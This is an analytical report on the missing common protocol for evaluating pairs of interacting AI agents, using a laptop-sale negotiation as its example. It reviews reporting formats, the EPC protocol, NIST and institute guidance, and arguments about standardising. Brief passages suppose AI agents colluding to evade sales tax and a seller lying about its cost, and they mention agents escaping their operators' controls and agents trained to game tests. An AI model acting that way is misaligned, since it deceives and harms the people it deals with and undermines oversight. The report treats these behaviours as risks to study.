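At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only a single party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Those cases may not be typical, and some of the organisations probably used different settings on purpose. Still, they suggest that independent teams often fail to get matching scores, the hardest condition for a standard to meet, even when testing one model.

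EvalEval, which runs the project's website, asks evaluators there to disclose details including the reasoning budget, output length, harness version and number of attempts. The site files every score under a benchmark, its subdivisions and a measure, with no level for a partner. A team could treat "Gemini-3-Pro as buyer" as a subdivision of the laptop test. This would work well for a fixed anchor, which is effectively part of the test, but less well when both models are under study.

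### EPC, a protocol for one kind of pair

*EPC* (2026) is a proposed protocol with a narrow scope. One model, the executor, answers questions, and another, the evaluator, judges which of two answers is better. The protocol measures whether the evaluator's preferences on one kind of task still affect how the executor approaches another kind.

The executor has 11 strategies, each with a weight that determines how often the program picks it. In each round, the evaluator compares an answer written with the chosen strategy to one written step by step. A win adds 0.08 to the strategy's weight and a loss subtracts 0.04, then the program rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If all 11 weights start at 0.091, a win raises the chosen strategy's weight to 0.158 and a loss lowers it to 0.053.

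After 30 rounds on text tasks, the program carries the weights over to 30 rounds of tasks about images described in words. It then compares the final weights with those from a run that used only the image tasks:

γ = ‖w(text, then image) − w(image only)‖ / ‖w(image only)‖

The vertical bars denote the length of a list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. With two strategies, final weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a γ of 0.59. Under the protocol, any γ above 0.5 is a substantial carry-over. A second comparison runs in the opposite direction, from image tasks to text.

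A bargaining protocol could copy much of EPC's design. EPC fixes the numerical settings and the baseline, and requires the full text of every task and prompt, the versions of both models and the random seed. Anyone who changes a core setting must add a label such as "AltLR" to the result. EPC also includes a set of artificial evaluators with known behaviour, so programmers can check that their version of the software calculates the right values. For the laptop sale, the equivalent would be a few prepared transcripts for which every team's program must calculate the same gains.

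The published results suggest the pairing matters. When DeepSeek's model judged its own answers, γ averaged 0.033 over 30 repetitions. When it judged a Qwen model's answers, γ averaged 0.893, but over only five repetitions and at a later date. The claim that scores can reverse within four weeks has weaker support. The paper illustrates it with a change in GPT-4o between May and June, but one of the two table rows it cites is for a Qwen model.

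EPC meets the first condition for a standard, since a stranger could follow its rules. There is less evidence that it meets the other two. The paper is anonymous while under review. EPC attributes its reference results to five independent studies but cites a single source for them, and it describes no use by an outside team. For now it is best read as one group's proposal, and judging whether its scores are reproducible would require results from another group.

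### A record for one negotiation

The table below shows a possible record of one laptop sale, with invented values. The last two columns show whether Every Eval Ever 0.2.2 and EPC's results file have a field for each item. "One side" means the format has room for only one of the two models. "No" means the item has no field of its own, though Every Eval Ever's catch-all field could hold it.

| Field | Example | Every Eval Ever | EPC |
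|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol version | Laptop sale 1.0, unchanged | No | Yes |
| Run number | 417 | Yes | No |
| Date | 6 October 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Tester's link to the developers | Independent of both | One side | No |
| Roles | GPT-5.2 sells, Gemini-3-Pro buys | No | Yes, for its own two roles |
| Exact model versions | One for each side | One side | Yes |
| Services running the models | OpenAI and Google | One side | Yes |
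| Prompts and goals | Full text for each side | One side | Yes |
| Scaffold and tools | Seller can look up costs, buyer has no tools | One side | No |
| Generation settings | Same token limit, effort "high" for both | One side | One side |
| Description of the partner | "Another AI agent" for both | No | No |
| Scenario | Cost $700, worth $1,000 to the buyer | Yes | Yes |
| Turn order and limit | Seller opens, ten rounds | Limit only | Limit only |
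| Repetition and random seed | Third of ten, seed 3 | Repetition only | Yes |
| Transcript | Every message, with its speaker's model | Messages, but one model name | No |
| Tokens used | 3,900 by the seller, 4,200 by the buyer | One side | No |
| Outcome | Price $850, each side gains $150 | Yes, as separate scores | No |
| Broken rules | None by either side | Yes, as separate scores | No |
| Judge | Model, version and full prompt | Yes | Yes |
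| Errors | One unreadable offer by the buyer, then a retry | Yes | Unreadable verdicts only |

Most of the gaps in Every Eval Ever exist because it allows only one model. A list of participants, each with a role, model, prompt and settings, would fill those gaps without changing how the format stores scores. Both formats would need a new field to describe the partner.

### What each tool could contribute

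A team could run the laptop test today by writing the rules itself, running the negotiations in MASEval and publishing the transcripts with a record like the one above. The next table compares the tools on what such a team would need. Its entries on support for pairs in Inspect and HAL draw partly on Emde and colleagues' assessment of rival tools.

| Tool | Runs two agents together | Keeps each side's record separate | Connects different agent software | Sets the prompts, roles and grading | Makes results comparable |
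|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | With extra programming | With extra programming | Partly | No, the user does | Detailed logs that convert to Every Eval Ever |
| Petri extension | Yes | Yes, with one judgement per target | No, the auditor sets up the targets | Partly, but the auditor improvises | Inspect logs |
| AgentBeats | Yes, according to its documentation | Depends on the assessor | Yes, through A2A and MCP | Each assessor sets its own | Public leaderboards planned |
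| MASEval | Yes | Yes | Yes, through adapters | No, the user or benchmark does | Structured reports |
| HAL | Only as a single combined agent | No | Yes, through a Python function | Each benchmark sets its own | Public leaderboard and logs |
| Every Eval Ever | Doesn't run tests | No, one model per record | Accepts results from many harnesses | No | Shared format, with many optional fields |
| Evaluation Cards | Doesn't run tests | No | Uses Every Eval Ever's data | No | Flags missing settings and conflicting scores |
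| EPC | Yes, an executor and an evaluator | Identifies both models | Works with models available online | Yes, for one kind of pair | Fixed settings and labels for changes |

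## Why no institution has set a common protocol

A team could write its own rules for the laptop sale and run the test with existing tools. Other teams would be more likely to adopt those rules if a body they trusted published them. The obvious candidates are the international network of government institutes, the US standards agency NIST and the AI companies themselves. As of late November 2026, none appeared to have published rules for testing two systems together.

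### What the official guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026. The guide covers automated tests of language models, mostly tests of capability, meaning how well a model can do a task. It excludes tests of agents and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Both exclusions apply to the laptop sale, because the buyer and seller are agents and whether the seller lies about its $700 cost is a matter of propensity.

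The guide's glossary defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model", which covers only one model at a time. For agents, the guide refers readers to other publications, including NIST's draft AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR. It lists three extra difficulties with agents: their reliability, the design of their scaffolds and the set-up of the isolated environment they run in. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it doesn't include interaction with other agents.

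Some of the guide's advice could be applied to pairs, but it would make the results less precise. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of test items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the reported result. A team with 20 negotiation scenarios would then report results on about five. Under the earlier assumptions about how much scores vary, with ten runs of each scenario, the margin of error for a pair's average would double from about 7 points to 14. The guide also says that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage, so the sensible response would be to write more scenarios.

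The network may cover agents later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members discussed unsolved problems in evaluating agents at a July meeting in Seoul, and it leaves the subject open for future publications.

### What NIST has produced

NIST released the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. The draft sets out voluntary practices, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. It covers agent systems, but NIST's announcement doesn't mention tests in which two of them interact. NIST promises guidance on further types of evaluation.

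Another programme followed on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to support industry-led standards, to encourage open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. "Protocol" here means a message format, and none of the aims is to measure how well agents interact once they are connected.

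The Initiative began with a request for information on agent security, a concept paper on identity and authorisation, and plans for meetings with industry. NIST was still working on identity in October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on the subject. Such work would help a shop confirm which company's agent is making an offer, but it would not show whether the two agents will reach a sound deal.

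NIST's other projects differ on how far tests should be standardised. In July it launched AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, any model that works with the programme's interface and meets its evaluation criteria may enter, though the first of four phases accepts only a few. In August NIST published a draft framework under which organisations would build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

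The two approaches can coexist, since a hospital and a shop need different tests, but only the first can produce scores comparable between organisations. It is also the closest NIST has to a basis for pair tests. A host with many models behind one interface could in principle connect two of them, though NIST has announced no plan to do so.

The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment on 24 November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, so the draft concerns tests of a person paired with a model, not of two models. Testing two AI systems together would raise many of the same questions about baselines and roles.

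### When several institutes ran the same test

The network's joint tests are the best available trials of standardisation, because government teams that wanted to agree compared their methods in detail. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first test, in which institutes from Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. The sources of disagreement are still relevant, although the model and benchmarks are now dated.

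All three institutes used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The table shows the scores as percentages. The SQuAD2.0 score, F1, combines precision and recall.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
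| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, the institutes all asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and gave it eight worked examples. Singapore and the US used the same eight, but their scores initially differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they allowed the model to write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the US score.

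The UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US's. The published margins are 0.6 for the UK and 0.5 for the US. If those are standard errors, the gap is about twice its own standard error, so a small difference in method may have remained after the debugging.

The SQuAD2.0 results raise a harder problem. The US team, which spent extra time improving its prompt, scored 9.4 points higher than the UK team, which used basic instructions. Neither team made a mistake. The US score is closer to what the model can do with help, while the UK score is closer to what it does with little help. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores across prompts. This is more informative than choosing one score, but a buyer still wouldn't know which to use.

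Testing agents brought further difficulties. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third trial. In one of its two parts, participants tested whether two agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. People checked the verdicts of two judge models and disagreed with one in about 23% of cases and with the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient.

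An error rate that high could change a conclusion. English runs had a pass rate of about 40%. If a judge made errors in 23% of runs, and every error passed an unsafe run, the measured pass rate would be about 63%. That is the worst case, since some errors probably failed safe runs instead.

In the other part, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on hacking exercises. They agreed to start with ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Each institute then varied some of the settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other, so the institutes recommend choosing such settings separately for each model. In a negotiation between these two models, using the same high temperature for both might handicap only one.

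The models also ran into software faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other means, but the faults may have made the success rates too low.

The early work on a common protocol tested one agent per run, so it did not cover pairs. Outsiders also can't reproduce the scores from the published summary, because the models are anonymized in it.

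The institutes had suitable statistics. They analysed the hacking results with a hierarchical model, which accounts for how results group, for example by task. NIST used a related method in AI 800-3, which analyses 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Adding a term for the partner to a hierarchical model would give something close to the earlier formula for seller, buyer and interaction effects.

### Two companies test each other's models

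OpenAI and Anthropic tried another form of cooperation in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August. The exercise showed that direct competitors can agree to such an arrangement.

The evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI did not produce a shared protocol, because each company chose its own tests and grading. It also examined how Claude and GPT models behave individually rather than with each other, so the results can't show what would happen if one sold a laptop to the other.

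### Disagreement about what to measure

Disagreement about what to measure is the best documented of the possible reasons why no common protocol exists. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found no single protocol covering several aspects of safety that evaluators had applied consistently across leading models, even when testing one model at a time. The benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardise parts of the task, such as testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, but organisations otherwise differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow, the judges they use and how they report results.

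Two reports can look contradictory just because they allowed different numbers of attempts. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a forbidden answer on each independent attempt, the success rate is 5% with one attempt and about 40% with ten. A buyer that may ask the seller ten times for its true cost has a similar advantage over one that may ask once.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, writes that without technical standards, outside assessors design their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare. It adds that its members often want different things from these assessments.

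Disagreement about how to test single models makes the lack of a protocol for pairs unsurprising, though this evidence does not prove that the disagreement prevented one. The designers of a pair protocol would have to settle the same questions for both systems, then decide whether joint gain, each system's share or honesty matters most.

### Rules for one model, and a risk without an owner

Official rules are mostly about individual models. Examples are the network's definition of an evaluation and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the network's guide, the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the test supports its conclusion), external validity (the results are informative about real use) and reproducibility (repeating the test gives the same result). A developer could meet all three requirements with its own method, so they don't create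 a common procedure even for one model.

The companies' safety frameworks have a similar focus. In the typical process the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer checks whether its model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, then whether its safeguards are good enough. Both steps concern one developer's model. Nothing in these rules forbids pair testing, so the claim that they have held it back is an inference.

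A further inference is that nobody takes responsibility for a risk that two companies share. Suppose a shop's sales agent built on GPT-5.2 and a buyer's agent built on Gemini-3-Pro agree to record a warranty as a gift to avoid sales tax. OpenAI and Google might each find that their own model behaves well in all their own tests, and each could reasonably regard the problem as the other's or the shop's.

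OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is consistent with this. The main subjects it lists for independent testers are biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming, and it doesn't mention how OpenAI's models interact with competitors' models. But this is weak evidence, because a company may run tests it doesn't list.

A government body could take responsibility instead. In the US, the natural candidate is the NIST centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is behind AI 800-2 and the Agent Standards Initiative, but it is poorly placed to take on more work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing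 its research.

That last claim needs qualifying. According to the same report, Congress had asked why the centre no longer released its findings on how safely particular systems performed, but the centre has continued to publish other work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre developed with two security agencies for handling agents that escape their operators' controls. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Together with the uplift draft, these publications suggest that the centre prioritises security and misuse, and that ordinary bargaining between commercial agents may rank too low for it to address.

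### Access, cost and turnover

Testers who want to study unreleased models face legal limits. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, an unreleased model's output counts as confidential information.

These limits could apply twice if a test paired unreleased models from OpenAI and Google, because the conversation would be the output of both. If Google's terms were similar to OpenAI's, the testers would need approval from both companies or would have to wait until both models were public. Either company could block a transcript that embarrassed it, even if the other wanted it published. This is an inference from OpenAI's terms alone, and OpenAI says it reviews publications only for confidentiality and accuracy.

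The limits are much looser for models already on sale. One of OpenAI's excerpts exempts the results of noncommercial research on generally available versions from confidentiality. The bargaining and cooperation studies described earlier show that researchers can connect public models from different companies and publish the results. Restricted access therefore helps explain why few people can test pairs before release, but not why nobody has agreed on rules for testing them after release.

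Repeating another team's work is harder than running a new test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, both of which are often difficult to get. Some testing techniques also reveal company secrets. These may include an agent's scaffold, and a test of a pair involves two scaffolds.

Cost is also a documented concern, but how much it matters depends on the test. The earlier plan of 80,000 runs would take about 1.5% of CAISSI's annual budget at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, and 24% at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's board games. At the higher price, most institutes could not afford a full grid, but they could still write the rules and try them on a few pairs. Affonso's whole study of cooperation cost less than $2,000.

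The cost to smaller evaluators may matter more, because a protocol that only rich institutes could afford would not become common. According to the network's guide, it is still an open question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice, and which steps a team with little money should put first.

The rapid turnover of models is the least convincing explanation. It harms tests that rely on a particular partner and makes scores go out of date, but the rules for recording a negotiation don't have to change when a company releases a new model. The institutes' lessons from Llama-3.1 405B about reading answers and limiting output still apply.

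A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. With so few benchmarks, that difference could be due to chance, and age may not be the main reason benchmarks saturate. A new pair test might saturate within two years, so its designers would need a way to add harder scenarios without rewriting all the rules.

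### The case for agreeing on rules now

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to standardise how they conduct, document and report their work, so that results from different providers can be compared. It favours developing methods and tools alongside longer-term standards rather than waiting until the science is finished. Its members would have to follow the resulting standards, which gives this position more weight than a routine call for research, and they have an interest in shaping those standards before a regulator does.

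In its announcement of the Agent Standards Initiative, NIST gives an economic reason for connecting agents. It expects a fragmented market and slower adoption if people can't trust agents and agents can't work with one another. The argument extends to testing, because a shop that can connect its selling agent to any buying agent has more need to know which combinations work badly.

Companies keep withdrawing models, so each year without common records also leaves gaps that nobody can fill later. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot found the causes of their disagreement on GSM8K because each had kept code and logs that the others could inspect.

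### The case for waiting

An early standard may lock in a poor measure. The network's guide warns that automatic grading can push evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily rather than what they want to know. In a laptop sale, price is easier to score than honesty. A protocol written in a hurry might make price the main outcome, and companies might then train their agents to negotiate better prices.

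Goodhart's law, a principle from economic policy, describes the general danger: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Ulurmak and Kurban use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which this can happen. The laptop sale could suffer from all of them:

- **Regressional:** The seller with the best score was partly lucky, so its real ability is lower than its score suggests.
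- **Extremal:** A higher deal rate is usually a good sign, but a seller that closes every deal may be accepting offers below cost.
- **Causal:** Honest sellers happen to write shorter messages, so a company trains its seller to be brief, which doesn't make it honest.
- **Adversarial:** A company learns that the test buyer adds $20 to its offer every round, and trains its seller to wait until the buyer reaches its budget.

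Ulurmak and Kurban are careful to treat these as possibilities that need evidence, since a suspicious score doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it.

Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built DualChem with CAISSI, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, so governments need their own tests with data that models have never seen. Scale has a commercial interest in this view because it makes such tests, but the concern is reasonable, and the Concordia contest may have had the same problem.

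In their report on the agent exercise, the UK's institute and its partners call agent testing "nascent" and say that traditional evaluation methods don't give reliable insight into how autonomous agents behave. If experts can't yet grade one agent reliably, a standard for testing pairs could make weak results look official.

### How far each side's replies go

The usual way to prevent training to the test is to keep the test data secret. An institution can publish the rules and some practice scenarios but withhold the final scenarios, as *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) indicates NIST does in its new programme. Outsiders then can't repeat the final test and have to trust the institution that runs it. A second institution with its own secret scenarios could provide a check, if both wrote their scenarios to the same specification.

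Test scenarios would also be harder to keep secret with pairs. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the scenario. If the buyer and seller models come from different companies, two developers receive it. OpenAI says it has offered some assessors an arrangement in which it retains none of their data, and a pair test would need the same promise from both companies.

Those who favour early standards can answer the worry about poor measures by numbering each version of the rules, as the network's guide recommends for evaluation software. Readers who saw a change from 1.0 to 2.0 would know that the design had changed significantly and that scores might no longer be comparable. Numbering makes a bad rule easier to replace, but companies that have tuned their agents to version 1.0 will have a reason to defend it, and researchers will be unable to compare some of their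 past results with new ones.

The objections are much stronger against some rules than others. Requiring everyone to use joint gain or price as the main outcome would be premature, because a shop and a marketplace have good reasons to choose differently. It is hard to see how a company could game a requirement to publish both agents' prompts, the token limits and how unreadable offers are handled. The 2024 pilot supports this distinction. The institutes could settle the causes of their disagreement on GSM8K without agreeing on what makes a model good, but on SQuAD2.0 they would first have had to decide whether to measure the model with basic instructions or at its best.
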